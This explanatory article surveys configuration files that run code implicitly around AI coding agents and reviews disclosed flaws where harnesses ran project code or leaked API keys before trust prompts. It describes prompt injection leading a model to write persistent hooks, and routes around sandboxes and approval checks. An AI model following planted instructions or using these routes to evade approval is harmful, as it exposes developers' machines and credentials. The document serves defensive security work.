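# Developer tool configuration as a hidden way for code to run and persist around AI coding agents

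## What does it mean for configuration to run code?

Developer tool configuration is the set of files that control how editors, version-control systems, build tools and similar programs behave in a particular project. Most entries in these files are preferences, such as indent width, but some name a program that the tool will start on the developer's machine when a certain event occurs. This is implicit execution, in which code runs as a side effect of an ordinary action, such as opening a folder, without anyone asking to run it.

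Programmers have long used configuration files that can run code, mostly to their benefit. This matters more now because coding agents, which are language models that use tools to read, edit and run code in a developer's environment, constantly work among these files. The software around the agents also reads several new kinds of configuration file.

### A project that formats its own code

The maintainers of a JavaScript project might want Prettier, a program that rewrites code into a standard layout, to run whenever someone commits (records a set of changes in the version-control system Git). They can do this with a hook, which Git's manual defines as a program that a user puts in a hooks directory so that it runs at a certain point in Git's work. The pre-commit hook runs just before a commit.

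Prettier's *Pre-commit Hook* gives a single setup command. It installs two helper packages, Husky and lint-staged, and adds an entry to package.json, the file in which a JavaScript project lists its dependencies and scripts. From then on, each commit goes like this:

1. The developer edits some files, marks them for inclusion and runs the commit command.
2. Git finds the pre-commit hook and starts it.
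3. The hook starts lint-staged, which looks up in its configuration which program to run on which files.
4. Lint-staged starts Prettier, which rewrites the files, and Git records the result.

The developer asked Git to record changes, and several other programs ran as well. If somebody had edited the entry to name a different formatter, step 4 would have run that one instead, even though the developer typed the same command.

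A colleague who downloads the project gets package.json but not the hook, because Git does not copy hooks. Biome's *Git Hooks*, a page in another formatter's documentation, describes the usual solution, which is a script entry in package.json that sets up the Husky hooks when the colleague installs the project's packages. After that one ordinary installation, the hook runs on every commit. This is a small and welcome case of persistence, meaning a change that makes code or instructions take effect again in later sessions.

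In coding agents, the software around the model also loads configuration. This software, called the harness, supplies context, runs tools and asks for permission as well. GitHub (2026) uses the word roughly this way in its July release notes for the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), which list Copilot, Claude and Codex as the available harnesses. Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) use it more narrowly in *Scanning the Harness*, a survey of public code repositories, to mean only the configuration.

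In a harness, a hook is a configuration entry that runs a command when a named event occurs, such as the start of an agent session. In an example from Anthropic's guide to hooks in Claude Code, its coding agent, an entry in a settings file in the project folder runs the code formatter Prettier after each edit that the model makes with its file-editing tools. When the hook succeeds, nothing appears in the conversation.

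A harness may also read declarations of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. A local MCP server runs as a process on the developer's machine. A harness also loads instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, as standing guidance for the model.

Among the 2,660 agent setups that Kapner and colleagues examined, 1,063 (40%) contained MCP configuration and 533 (20%) contained hook or settings files. These shares cannot be generalized to all software projects, because the researchers searched where people advertise agent tooling and kept only setups with at least two kinds of component. They also counted declarations, and whether a declared program ever starts depends on the harness that reads the file and how the user has set up that harness.

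### Who writes it, what triggers it, who approves it

To judge a configuration file's risk, it helps more to ask who can write it, what event triggers the program it names, and who approves the run than to look at its name or format.

In the formatting example, anyone who gets a change accepted into the project can alter package.json. An entry like that is a project-scoped setting, which the tool reads from the project folder, so whoever supplies the project controls it. By contrast, the machine's administrator sets managed settings, and a project cannot override them. Git similarly respects certain safety settings only in "protected" configuration outside the repository. Its documentation says this is meant to stop untrusted repositories from tampering with them.

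It also matters which settings file takes precedence when two conflict. Claude Code has a switch that turns off all hooks, but according to Anthropic, a project's settings file can override the user's setting for it. Hooks in managed settings keep running unless the administrator turns them off too.

The event that triggers the code determines how much chance a person has to inspect it first. A build script runs when somebody starts a build, but a program that starts when a folder opens or an agent session begins may run before the developer has read any of the project.

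Nobody approves the formatter each time it runs. The colleague in effect agreed to it by installing the packages. Other tools seek approval more openly, by showing a trust prompt before they treat a newly opened folder as safe. Anthropic's security documentation describes one that Claude Code shows when a user starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder. MCP servers that the project declares have their own prompt, although some kinds of session skip it.

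A sandbox enforces limits on which files, processes and networks a program can reach, regardless of what the user approves at a permission prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that in Claude Code's manual mode, the boundary around the working folder is only a permission prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The user has to turn on sandboxing to restrict such commands at the operating system level.

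### With the model or without it

If a program nobody asked for runs on a developer's machine while a coding agent is open, the model may have had no part in it. Nizry notes in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* that much of the security discussion concerns new risks from language models, while old flaws such as trusting configuration files still apply.

A command can run in two ways. The harness, Git or the editor can run it without consulting the model, because a file names the command and the triggering event occurs. Anthropic describes this as the purpose of hooks, which ensure that certain actions always happen "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them". The model can also decide to run a command after reading some text. That text may be a legitimate instruction file or an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material the agent reads, which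 the model follows as if they came from its user. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* warns that an agent can pull any file into its context, and that any of those files could in theory contain this kind of attack.

The distinction matters because the defences differ. Even a model that never followed a planted instruction would not protect against a hook, because the hook's command runs without the model evaluating it. Turning off hooks does not prevent a model from following instructions in a text file to run a command.

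In practice, each path can lead to the other. A hook can add text to the model's context when a session starts. Users can also ask Claude to write a hook for them, and Claude Code normally picks up edits to its hook settings while it is running. If a planted instruction got a model to make such an edit, the harness would then run the hook without the model having to follow the instruction again. Anyone investigating an incident therefore has to find out both what ran the command and what wrote the configuration file.

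### Why Git leaves hooks behind

Git's developers addressed this problem long before coding agents existed, and their solution still affects what an agent finds on disk. When someone clones a repository, downloading the project and its history from another copy, Git transfers neither hooks nor local configuration. Git's *clone*, a note on a 2024 code change, explains that hooks start out disabled and that a new repository receives only disabled samples. Git's manual therefore describes it as generally safe to clone a repository with untrusted content and inspect its history.

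A repository's safety depends on how it was copied. Someone who unpacks a zip file of a whole repository also gets its .git directory, where Git keeps hooks and local settings that still take effect. By default, Git refuses to work in a repository that belongs to another user, but this does not help with the zip file because whoever unpacks it owns the files. The Git manual warns against running Git commands in the unpacked repository and recommends making a fresh clone of it and working in that.

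In *clone*, the note on a later change, Schindelin lists six past vulnerabilities that show why this rule matters. They should have been minor, but they became serious because an attacker could get files written inside the .git directory during a clone. Those files could include a hook, which Git then ran at the end of the clone, before the user could see the code.

In *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, Nieder (2017) proposed that Git accept only settings on a safe list from a repository and take all others from the user's own files. Linux's perf tool had already stopped reading configuration from the current folder. Jeff King replied that a great many Git settings can run commands, so anyone marking the unsafe ones individually would probably miss some, and that any loss of function would affect a lot of people. He preferred a list of safe settings to a list of dangerous ones, but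 suspected that some innocent-looking option would still turn out to be exploitable. Stefan Beller, who favoured tightening the rules, said Git's existing security promise covered clone and fetch but not "here is a zip of my whole repo".

The argument came back in 2022, after a vulnerability on shared machines. In *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, Stolee (2022) described two views among the people he had talked to. Some thought Git must withstand hostile remote machines but may assume that the data on disk comes from trusted people. Others thought users expect Git commands to be as safe as a text editor. Stolee called running external programs a key extensibility feature and noted that most of the settings that do this need to vary by repository. He also worried that security risks would remain for as long as repository data could lead to execution. He proposed letting repositories choose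 only among programs that the user or administrator had already listed, which would break existing setups and probably require a new major version. He did not hold Git responsible when a person clones a project and then builds it, because that person has had the chance to check the project and Git takes no part in the build.

The security researcher justinsteven, in *Git honours embedded bare repos, and exploitation via core.fsmonitor*, initially took the settings to be "features, not bugs" and blamed any tool that runs Git unprompted on an untrustworthy repository. He had the strong sense that Git's security team agreed. Some makers of such tools told him instead that running Git on a hostile repository should not be dangerous. Git's position is easy to defend when a person types each command, but harder when other software runs Git as soon as a folder opens, as many editors did.

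### Editors begin to ask

By then, editors did much more than show text. Dias (2021), in *Workspace Trust*, explains the reasoning of the VS Code team, which had until then added a separate permission prompt wherever somebody found a way for a project to run code, including one for notebooks and another for ESLint, a code checker that ran as soon as a project loaded. Dias describes the result as a game of whack-a-mole in which users faced several slightly different questions, none of which covered the whole project.

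The team replaced these with a single question about whether the user trusts the folder's authors. The question is about authors because the editor cannot determine whether code is malicious, but the user may know where the code came from. If the user answers no, the editor enters Restricted Mode, which disables features that could run the project's code.

The team had first tried a less intrusive design. Folders opened in Restricted Mode, marked by small icons, and the trust prompt appeared only when a feature needed it. In tests, people ignored the notification, thought they had broken something and spent their time troubleshooting. So the team decided to ask up front, in a dialog that blocked everything else.

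Other editors made similar changes. Microsoft (2021) announced trusted locations and a restricted mode for Visual Studio 2022, citing the spread of open-source code. JetBrains introduced Trusted Projects in December 2021, after researchers reported that opening a folder could run code through Git.

Since the June releases, VS Code by default opens new folders in Restricted Mode with a banner instead of a dialog, so people can browse a folder before deciding whether to trust it (GitHub, 2026). Agents will not run there until the user trusts the folder. Zed, another editor, also starts every project restricted, because project settings may require it to start MCP servers or language servers (helper programs that analyse code).

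### What coding agents add

A coding agent can trigger the same older mechanisms and gives them more opportunities to run. GitHub's July notes describe agent sessions that each work in an isolated copy of the repository, so one developer can run several at once. This isolation keeps the sessions' edits separate, but it doesn't limit what a program started in one of those copies can access.

Harnesses also call developer tools in the background. Nizry found that Claude Code ran Git commands at startup before the user had answered the trust prompt, a flaw Anthropic patched in late 2025. Even in manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking, including `git status`. These commands are meant only to read, but Git may still start a helper program named in the repository's configuration, as justinsteven showed with `git status`.

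Agents can also write these files. Before agents, a project's configuration changed when a person edited it, when an installer ran or when an update arrived from elsewhere. An agent with permission to edit a project can change its configuration in the middle of an unrelated task. The person approving the change may see it as one more edit among many, and often no person reviews it at all. Claude Code's interactive terminal sessions now start by default in auto mode, in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place, although Claude Code approves some actions outright and still asks the user about others.

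Code started by a configuration file runs with the developer's privileges. Unless a sandbox restricts it, a program that a hook starts can generally read what the developer can read and use the credentials stored on the machine. Dias pointed out in 2021, before coding agents were common, that attackers want developers' machines for the access tokens they hold and because the software a developer writes can spread an attack to other people.

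## Which files and settings can start code in a developer's environment?

Editors, coding agents, Git, package managers, build tools and shells all read files that can specify a program to run. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* lists VS Code, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, npm, Composer and Bundler among the tools whose configuration can contain a shell command. Some run the command when somebody installs packages or runs tests, while others run it when a folder opens or an agent session starts, usually after a one-time trust prompt.

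The table groups these files by the event that triggers them and gives the defaults in recent versions. A file comes with a clone only if someone committed it. Where the table lists the approval as "the command itself", a person approves by running the install, build or test command. If a coding agent runs the command, the harness may prompt for permission first.

| Event and mechanism | Usual purpose | Location | Comes with a clone? | Approval by default | Effect in later sessions |
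| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Folder opens: VS Code task | Start a compiler or test watcher | `.vscode/tasks.json` | Yes | Folder trust, then a one-time choice about automatic tasks | Runs whenever the folder opens, once allowed |
| Folder opens: editor setting that names a program | Choose a code checker or formatter | `.vscode/settings.json` | Yes | Folder trust | Stays in force |
| Container opens: dev-container command | Give everyone the same tools | `devcontainer.json` | Yes | Folder trust and a choice to open the container | Some run at creation, others at every start |
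| Agent session: hook | Format code, send notifications, block commands | `.claude/settings.json`, `.codex` folder, or the user's own files | Project files only | Claude Code: folder trust. Codex: folder trust and a review of the hook | Active in every session |
| Agent session: local MCP server | Give the agent more tools | `.mcp.json` (Claude Code), `.codex/config.toml` (Codex), or the user's own files | Project files only | Claude Code: a separate prompt. Codex: folder trust | Starts again in each session |
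| Agent session: environment setting | Set variables that the project needs | `env` entry in Claude Code's settings files | Project file only | Folder trust for most values | Applies in each session |
| Agent session: helper command | Draw a status line, fetch credentials | Claude Code's settings files | Project file only | Folder trust | Applies in each session |
| `git status`: file-monitor helper | Speed up large repositories | Git configuration | No | None | Stays until someone removes it |
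| Git adds or checks out a file: clean or smudge filter | Convert file contents | Command in Git configuration, file patterns in `.gitattributes` | Only the patterns | None | Stays until someone removes it |
| Git commit, checkout or merge: Git hook | Format or check code | `.git/hooks`, or a folder that Git configuration names | No, but an install script can set it up | None | Runs at each such event |
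| Package install: npm script | Compile components, set up Git hooks | `package.json` of the project and its dependencies | Project's own file | The command itself; pnpm also wants approval for dependencies' scripts | Runs at later installs; files it wrote remain |
| Package install: Composer script or plugin | Generate files, clear caches | `composer.json` | Yes | The command itself; plugins need separate permission | Runs at later installs; files it wrote remain |
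| Package install: Bundler file | List Ruby dependencies | `Gemfile` | Yes | The command itself | Runs whenever Bundler reads it |
| Build: makefile or task-runner file | Compile and package software | `Makefile`, `package.json` and similar | Yes | The command itself | Runs at each build |
| Test: test configuration | Prepare test data and settings | `conftest.py`, `jest.config.js` and similar | Yes | The command itself | Runs at each test run |
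| Shell starts: profile file | Set search paths and shortcuts | `~/.bashrc`, `~/.zshrc` and similar | No | None | Runs in every new shell |
| Shell enters a project: environment loader | Load project variables | `.envrc`, `.env` | Often | direnv asks; other loaders vary | Runs on each entry |
| Language runtime starts: startup file or variable | Measure or debug programs | Installed language environment, or environment variables | Usually not | None | Runs at each start |

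### Opening a folder

A VS Code task lets a developer start an outside tool, such as a compiler, from inside the editor. A task normally runs only when someone chooses it, but Microsoft's *Integrate with External Tools via Tasks* describes an option to run it when the folder opens. A team might use this option to start a compiler that rebuilds the project after every save.

VS Code used to run automatic tasks in any trusted folder without a separate prompt. The release described in Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) turned them off by default. A developer who trusts a folder containing an automatic task now gets a single prompt to allow or disallow automatic tasks there. The answer covers the whole workspace, so allowing them probably also allows any that a colleague adds later. Automatic tasks never run in an untrusted folder, whatever the setting.

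Ordinary editor settings can also determine what runs, because some hold the path of a program. VS Code ignores some of these settings in Restricted Mode, and its *Workspace Trust* page gives the example of one that specifies which program the PHP extension uses to check code. An extension may also pass a setting's value to a command-line program as an option, which Microsoft's guidance for extension authors describes as a possible attack route.

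Even a security scanner can run a project's code. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* explains that its extension may call pip, Gradle, Maven, Yarn or npm to identify a project's dependencies, and that this can execute code on the user's computer. The extension therefore checks whether the workspace is trusted before scanning.

A dev container is a prepared environment, usually a Docker container, in which the editor runs a project's tools. Its configuration can list commands to run at several stages, such as when the container is created and each time it starts. Most of these commands run inside the container, but `initializeCommand` runs on the host machine, outside the container's protection, so reviewers should read that entry first.

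### Starting an agent session

Claude Code can run hooks when a session starts or ends, when the user submits a prompt, before and after tool calls, and at many other points. According to Anthropic's documentation, a hook can run a shell command, send the event to a web address, call a tool on an MCP server, ask a Claude model a question, or start a subagent, which is a second agent that works on part of the task. One of Anthropic's examples is a safety script that inspects shell commands before they run and blocks forced deletion of a whole folder.

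Since January 2026, VS Code has also read hooks from Claude Code's settings files, so that people who use both tools need only one set (Microsoft). A `.claude` folder in a downloaded project may therefore run code even for a team that uses only VS Code.

Coding agents differ in which of these mechanisms need a second approval. In OpenAI's Codex, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), a developer must trust the project and then review the exact definition of each command hook. But Codex starts a project's local MCP servers on project trust alone, even if the model never uses their tools. Claude Code asks for separate approval of a project's MCP servers but has no equivalent review for its hooks. Someone who switches between the two could easily expect an approval prompt that the other tool doesn't show.

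Several other Claude Code settings run commands, and a search for the word "hooks" alone would miss all of them. Anthropic's *Settings reference* includes one that draws a status line below the prompt and one that suggests file names as the user types. Others fetch a fresh login credential or generate headers for usage reporting, and Anthropic notes that the header command runs at startup and periodically afterwards. When an administrator allows only managed hooks, Claude Code also restricts the status-line and file-suggestion commands to managed settings.

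Skills are folders of written instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. They may also contain scripts, and the model usually decides whether to run them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the same skill can run inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with full local privileges under Claude Code. A skill can also contain a command that Claude Code runs itself, and Claude Code inserts the output into the skill's text before the model sees it. Anthropic provides a setting that disables these commands in skills from users, projects and plugins.

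Environment settings can also start code, but less directly. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts, and Claude Code passes the variables in its settings files to the programs it launches. Most are harmless, but some runtimes treat certain variables as options or as places to look for code. Datadog Security Labs argues that a list of forbidden names will always be incomplete, because any program can use a variable in these ways.

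Claude Code ignores most of a project's environment variables until the user trusts the folder, and it never accepts variables that redirect usage reporting from a project file (Anthropic). Deleting a variable from the file doesn't unset it in a running session, although the session does pick up new and changed values when someone saves the file (Anthropic).

### Asking Git for status or checking out files

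`git status` has to find which files have changed, which is slow in a repository with hundreds of thousands of files. A file-monitor helper speeds this up by watching the disk and giving Git a list of changed files. Git has a built-in monitor on some systems, but its configuration can name an external program instead. Using this kind of helper, justinsteven showed that `git status` can run code.

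Clean and smudge filters change a file's contents on the way into and out of Git. The smudge filter runs when Git writes a file into the working folder, and the clean filter runs when Git stores the file. `git status` may also run the clean filter when it needs to compare contents. Git LFS, an extension for large files, uses both filters to keep small pointers in the repository and the real files on a server.

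The project's `.gitattributes` file specifies which files need a filter and the filter's name, while Git configuration holds the command that the filter runs. Cloning copies `.gitattributes` but not the configuration. A freshly cloned project can therefore use a filter that the user has already installed, but it can't supply a new command. Stolee proposed a similar arrangement for Git's other settings.

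Git hooks can also be split in this way. Husky, the package from the formatting example, points Git at hook files inside the project folder, and those files run scripts that the project keeps under version control. After a developer's initial setup, any update to the project can change what the hook does.

### Installing packages

Package managers run code during installation because some packages have to compile a component for the user's machine or generate files before they work. In npm, `package.json` can contain scripts with reserved names that run before or after installation. Dependencies can have these scripts too, so one install may run scripts written by people the developer has never heard of.

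npm long ran dependencies' scripts without asking. Its competitor pnpm stopped doing so by default with version 10, in January 2025, and now expects the project to list the dependencies whose scripts may run. The project's own scripts still run. Anyone assessing a project has to know which package manager and version its developers use, since the same `package.json` can behave differently.

Composer, the PHP package manager, runs the main project's scripts and ignores those of its dependencies. Dependencies can still bring in plugins that run inside Composer, but these have needed explicit permission since version 2.2. Bundler's `Gemfile` is a Ruby program, although it looks like a list of Ruby packages. Bundler executes the file to read it, so any code in it runs before Bundler installs anything.

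### Building and testing

Developers expect a build to run commands, but they may not expect commands to run when they only preview a build or list a project's tasks. A makefile can run commands while `make` reads it, even if the user has asked only for a preview. Some task runners have to execute a project's task file to find the tasks in it.

This may be why editors ask users to trust a folder so early. In Restricted Mode, VS Code won't even list a project's tasks until the user trusts the folder. According to its documentation, the third-party extension Workspace Tasks also won't parse makefiles, `package.json` scripts or similar files until then.

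Test tools also run code from configuration files. The Python test tool pytest imports a file called `conftest.py` before it runs any tests, and the JavaScript tool Jest accepts a configuration file written in JavaScript. Running even one harmless test executes these files. Coding agents run tests frequently, often under a standing approval, so test configuration probably runs more often than anything else in the table except Git's helpers and shell startup files.

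### Starting a shell or language runtime

A shell reads its profile files each time it starts. These files belong to the user, so a cloned project can't include them, but any program running as that user can normally edit them. A change to a profile file affects every project and agent that opens a shell that reads it.

Some developers set up their shells to load variables from a project's `.env` file when they enter the folder, and some setups can run its contents as commands. VS Code therefore blocks its terminal in Restricted Mode, although a setting introduced in January 2026 lets developers open one if their shells don't run project files this way. The tool direnv, which is stricter than most, requires the user's approval before it runs a file called `.envrc`, and again if the file changes.

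Language runtimes have startup files too. Python, for instance, tries to import an optional module called `sitecustomize` whenever it starts. Testers use this module to measure how much of a program their tests cover. It normally sits among the installed packages, away from the project's source code, so few reviewers would look there.

### When the entry stays the same and the code changes

Many configuration entries refer to code stored elsewhere. One example in Microsoft's guide to tasks gives only a type, "npm", and a script name, "lint". The command itself is in `package.json` and may start a program that reads another configuration file. Another example takes the path of a Python formatter from a separate editor setting. In both cases, somebody can change what the task does without editing `tasks.json`.

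References usually take one of these forms:

- **A path to a script.** A hook entry might name a file in the project's `.claude/hooks` folder. Anyone who can edit that file can change the hook's behaviour and leave the entry alone.
- **A package.** An MCP entry might tell npm to fetch and run a server by name. If the entry gives no version, Kapner and colleagues note, later installations or updates can select different code. A copy already on the machine may delay the change, so two developers with identical files can be running different servers.
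- **A bare program name.** If an entry says only `node`, the operating system looks through a list of folders, called the search path, and runs the first match. A change to the list, or a new file in an earlier folder, can make the same name start a different program.

Approving an entry often doesn't cover the code it runs. Codex stores a hash of each hook definition that the user reviews, so it can detect changes to the definition. Datadog Security Labs points out that the hash doesn't cover the scripts or programs that the definition names. direnv has a similar gap, because its check covers the main `.envrc` file but not a second one that the first loads.

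Developers can partly control which code a configuration file runs by making its references more specific. A version number fixes which release of an MCP server package runs, but the package's dependencies also need a lockfile, which records their exact versions. A full path means the system doesn't have to search for a program, but someone could still replace the file at that path. A reviewer therefore has to follow each reference to the code that will run.

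### Which setting wins

The same setting can appear in several files with different values. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* gives the order that Claude Code follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. Managed settings, which an organization deploys.
2. Settings that the user passes on the command line, for one session.
3. Project local settings, in `.claude/settings.local.json`, for one person in one project.
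4. Shared project settings, in `.claude/settings.json`, for everyone who works on the project.
5. User settings, in the home folder, for one person in all projects.

A project's settings override the user's. If a developer turns off an interface feature for all projects but a team's shared file turns it on, the feature is on in that project unless the developer turns it off again in the local file. This order suits teams, but it also lets a downloaded project override choices its new user made earlier. VS Code, npm and Git follow a similar order.

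Anthropic makes exceptions where this would be dangerous. Since version 2.1.257, a project can't switch Claude Code into a mode that skips permission prompts. Rules in a project's shared file that allow actions take effect only after the user trusts the folder, while rules that forbid an action or require Claude Code to ask first apply at once. Anthropic's *Managed settings* mentions a few security settings for which a stricter value from a lower level applies even when the organization has set a looser one.

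Lists, including lists of hooks, follow a different rule. Claude Code combines them across levels, so a developer with no hooks of their own still gets the project's. Adding a managed hook doesn't remove anyone else's hooks. An administrator has to turn on a separate setting to block hooks from users, projects and most plugins.

The project local file sits inside the project folder but counts as the user's own. When a user approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the approval there for later sessions. Claude Code applies these approvals without waiting for folder trust, unless Git tracks the file, because a tracked file could have come from someone else. In a Git repository on macOS or Linux, one approval usually covers the whole repository, including the extra working copies that parallel agent sessions use.

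The order also depends on where the agent runs. A Claude Code cloud session works on a fresh clone and doesn't read the user's own settings or a policy file on the user's laptop. It does read the project's shared settings in most sessions with a single repository. To apply its rules there, an organization has to deliver them from Anthropic's servers or, if it hosts the environment itself, build them into the machine image.

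## Why has code run before the developer agreed to trust the project?

Most project files that can start code are supposed to do so only after the user has trusted the folder. This protects the user only if the harness waits for the user's answer. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several coding agents that did not wait. These agents began setting up as soon as they started, and some of the setup steps ran commands from the project's files while the trust prompt was still on the screen or before it had appeared.

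A harness has ordinary reasons to start work before the developer agrees to trust the project. It needs settings before it can do much, and the model is more useful if its first message includes the current Git branch and a list of changed files. These steps can run code from the project, as when `git status` runs its file-monitor helper, though to a programmer they probably look like reading.

### The order of events

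A safe startup would go roughly like this:

1. The developer starts the agent in a folder.
2. The harness reads managed settings and the user's own settings. It checks a record kept outside the project to see whether the user already trusts this folder.
3. If not, the harness shows the trust prompt and waits. Until the user answers, it starts no program that the project's files can influence and sends nothing to an address that they supply.
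4. Once the user agrees, the harness reads the project's settings, asks Git about the branch and the changed files, and starts hooks and any MCP servers that the user has approved.
5. The model receives its first message.

In most of the affected versions, some of step 4 happened before the user answered the prompt in step 3. In two cases the harness relied on a project file in step 2, and the prompt never appeared. The model was not involved in any of this.

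The attacker also has to get the files onto the developer's machine. An ordinary clone includes a project's `.claude/settings.json` file but not its Git configuration, so flaws that rely on the settings file are much easier to exploit than those that rely on Git configuration.

### Check Point's findings in Claude Code

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point described three flaws they had found in Claude Code. Anthropic fixed all three before the researchers published their findings on 25 February 2026.

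Only two of these flaws let code run before the user agreed to trust the project. In the other, which the researchers reported in July 2025, a project's hook ran without further confirmation as soon as the user accepted the trust prompt. The researchers had expected a second prompt, because the first mentioned executing files "with your permission". Anthropic rewrote the warning in August, and its advisory, which GitLab reproduces, acknowledged that users may not have understood the old wording.

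The next flaw is CVE-2025-59536. Claude Code normally asks before it starts a project's MCP servers, but two settings approve them in advance, one for all of a project's servers and one for servers listed by name. Teams use these settings so that new colleagues don't have to do the setup themselves. Claude Code accepted both settings from the project's own settings file, so whoever supplied the servers could also approve them. When the researchers tried this with a calculator program, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before anyone had answered it.

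Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 3 September 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 22 September. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) lists 1.0.111 as the first fixed version. Donenfeld and Vanunu explain that the servers now wait for the user's approval, even if the project's settings file approves them.

The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, leaked a credential without starting any program on the developer's machine. A project can supply an environment setting that determines the address to which Claude Code sends its model requests. The researchers set this address to their own monitoring tool and saw several requests arrive before they could respond to the trust dialog. Every request contained the user's full API key, the secret that identifies a paying account. Some also seemed to contain recent commit messages and file names from the repository.

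A stolen key can affect more than one developer, because Anthropic's customers can group their keys into workspaces with shared file storage. In the researchers' test, a single key was enough to read, add and delete files that other members of the workspace had stored. Anthropic made a broader fix this time, and Claude Code now makes no network requests until the user has accepted the prompt.

The published dates for this fix are not quite consistent. Donenfeld and Vanunu's timeline for Check Point gives 28 December 2025. However, *CVE-2026-21852*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), lists 2.0.65 as the first fixed version, and Nizry reports that the later version 2.0.71 already contained other fixes by 16 December. Users may therefore have had this fix a couple of weeks earlier than Check Point's timeline suggests.

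### A mistake that editors had already made

Nizry, a researcher at the code-analysis company Sonar, started from a log of every file Claude Code opened and every command it ran before the trust dialog. He recognised `git status` in the log because Sonar had written about the same problem in editors. Microsoft had fixed it in VS Code 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891). *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, by the developer paddo (2026), says that after the fix VS Code ran Git operations only once the user had trusted the workspace. JetBrains had fixed the problem in version 2021.3.1 of its editors. Nizry lists the JetBrains flaw as CVE-2022-24346, but paddo lists it as CVE-2022-24345.

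Anthropic made a narrower change in November 2025, when Claude Code 2.0.34 stopped running `git status` before the user accepted the dialog. Nizry then examined version 2.0.50 and found that it still ran five other Git commands before the user accepted it. The first settings he tried had no effect on these commands, partly because Claude Code captured Git's output instead of showing it in a terminal. He eventually found that the command that read the commit history could be made to start a signature-checking program, and that the repository's configuration could specify which program.

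He also found two routes that did not involve Git. Claude Code ran a project's credential-fetching helper at startup, before the dialog, and a project could define a hook that also ran before it. Both are set in the project's `.claude/settings.json`, so a plain clone would have delivered them. Version 2.0.71 fixed these routes and the remaining Git one.

Other researchers found the same kind of fault elsewhere in the startup sequence. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (November 2025) concerns Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. Claude Code checked Yarn's version number before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Even to report its version, Yarn first loads the project's configuration, which can include plugins.

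OpenAI's Codex had a similar problem in 2025. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260*, tested how it handled configuration supplied by a project. Version 0.23.0 and earlier loaded a project's environment file and Codex settings without asking the user, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Codex then immediately ran the commands in the MCP section of those settings.

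### When the prompt never appeared

Two flaws from 2026 are slightly different. In both, Claude Code skipped the trust prompt because of a file that came with the project, rather than running code before the prompt appeared.

NVD's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) explains that versions before 2.1.53 determined the permission mode from the settings files, including the project's, before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. A project that selected the mode without permission prompts therefore opened in that mode without showing the trust dialog. NVD classifies this as relying on untrusted input in a security decision. Anthropic first fixed only the dialog and later barred projects from selecting that mode.

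The second flaw arose because Claude Code let one approval cover all of a repository's working copies, which Git calls worktrees. It identified a copy's project by reading a small file that Git normally writes, but it did not check the contents. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068*, an attacker could prepare a repository in which this file pointed to a folder the victim had already trusted. Claude Code would then skip the trust dialog and run the repository's hooks.

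The attacker had to know or guess the location of a trusted folder, which makes the attack harder to use against strangers. It might be easy enough against a company where everyone keeps the same project in the same place. The flaw first appeared in version 2.1.63, after Anthropic had fixed the previous way to bypass the dialog, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.84.

### GitSpawn

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws, under the name GitSpawn, in seven command-line coding agents: goose, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that in each case the agent ran a command named in a repository's Git configuration. Manifold said it had found the same pattern in other agents, which it did not name.

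The cause was mostly the one Nizry had found in Claude Code, a background Git call that started the repository's file-monitor helper. The harness starts Git itself, outside the sandbox it applies to the model's commands, so the helper runs with all the user's privileges and no approval prompt. In goose, the fault was in a command that reviews code changes, which ran the command in the configuration before goose had contacted a model.

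GitSpawn affects developers only if the project arrives as files with its `.git` folder intact, for example in a zip archive, on a shared drive or USB stick, or through a folder that syncs between machines. An ordinary clone, fetch or pull does not expose them to it (paddo).

This makes the flaws much less alarming than some headlines suggested. Developers who only clone projects from a hosting service were not at risk from them. But paddo points out that people also give agents a client's archive or a colleague's folder. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, so it is hard to judge how many developers were exposed. The flaws in Claude Code's own settings files also affected cloned projects, and were probably the greater danger for most people.

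The Hacker News reports that Claude Code stopped running `git status` before the trust dialog in version 2.0.34, released on 5 November 2025, and that Manifold found the same startup behaviour again in version 2.1.193, released on 25 June 2026. The later release came less than two months after Sonar published its account of the original flaw. Anthropic closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of another received the same day, and fixed the problem in version 2.1.196.

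That fix has had one small independent test. paddo used Claude Code 2.1.259 to open an untrusted repository whose file-monitor setting named a harmless script, and Claude Code did not run the script. Running Git by hand in the same repository did run it, so the test could have detected the flaw. However, the test covered only Claude Code's non-interactive mode, and most people start it interactively.

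**OpenAI's records.** OpenAI published three records about Codex on the same day as Manifold's post, crediting three unrelated research groups:

- OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers the file-monitor setting, in both the command-line and desktop versions. Codex collected information about the repository without switching the setting off.
- OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) covers the desktop app, which inspected the repository as soon as a user opened a workspace. A filter command in the repository's configuration could run at that point, with no trust prompt.
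- OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) also covers the desktop app, whose automatic Git operations accepted the repository's own choice of hooks folder.

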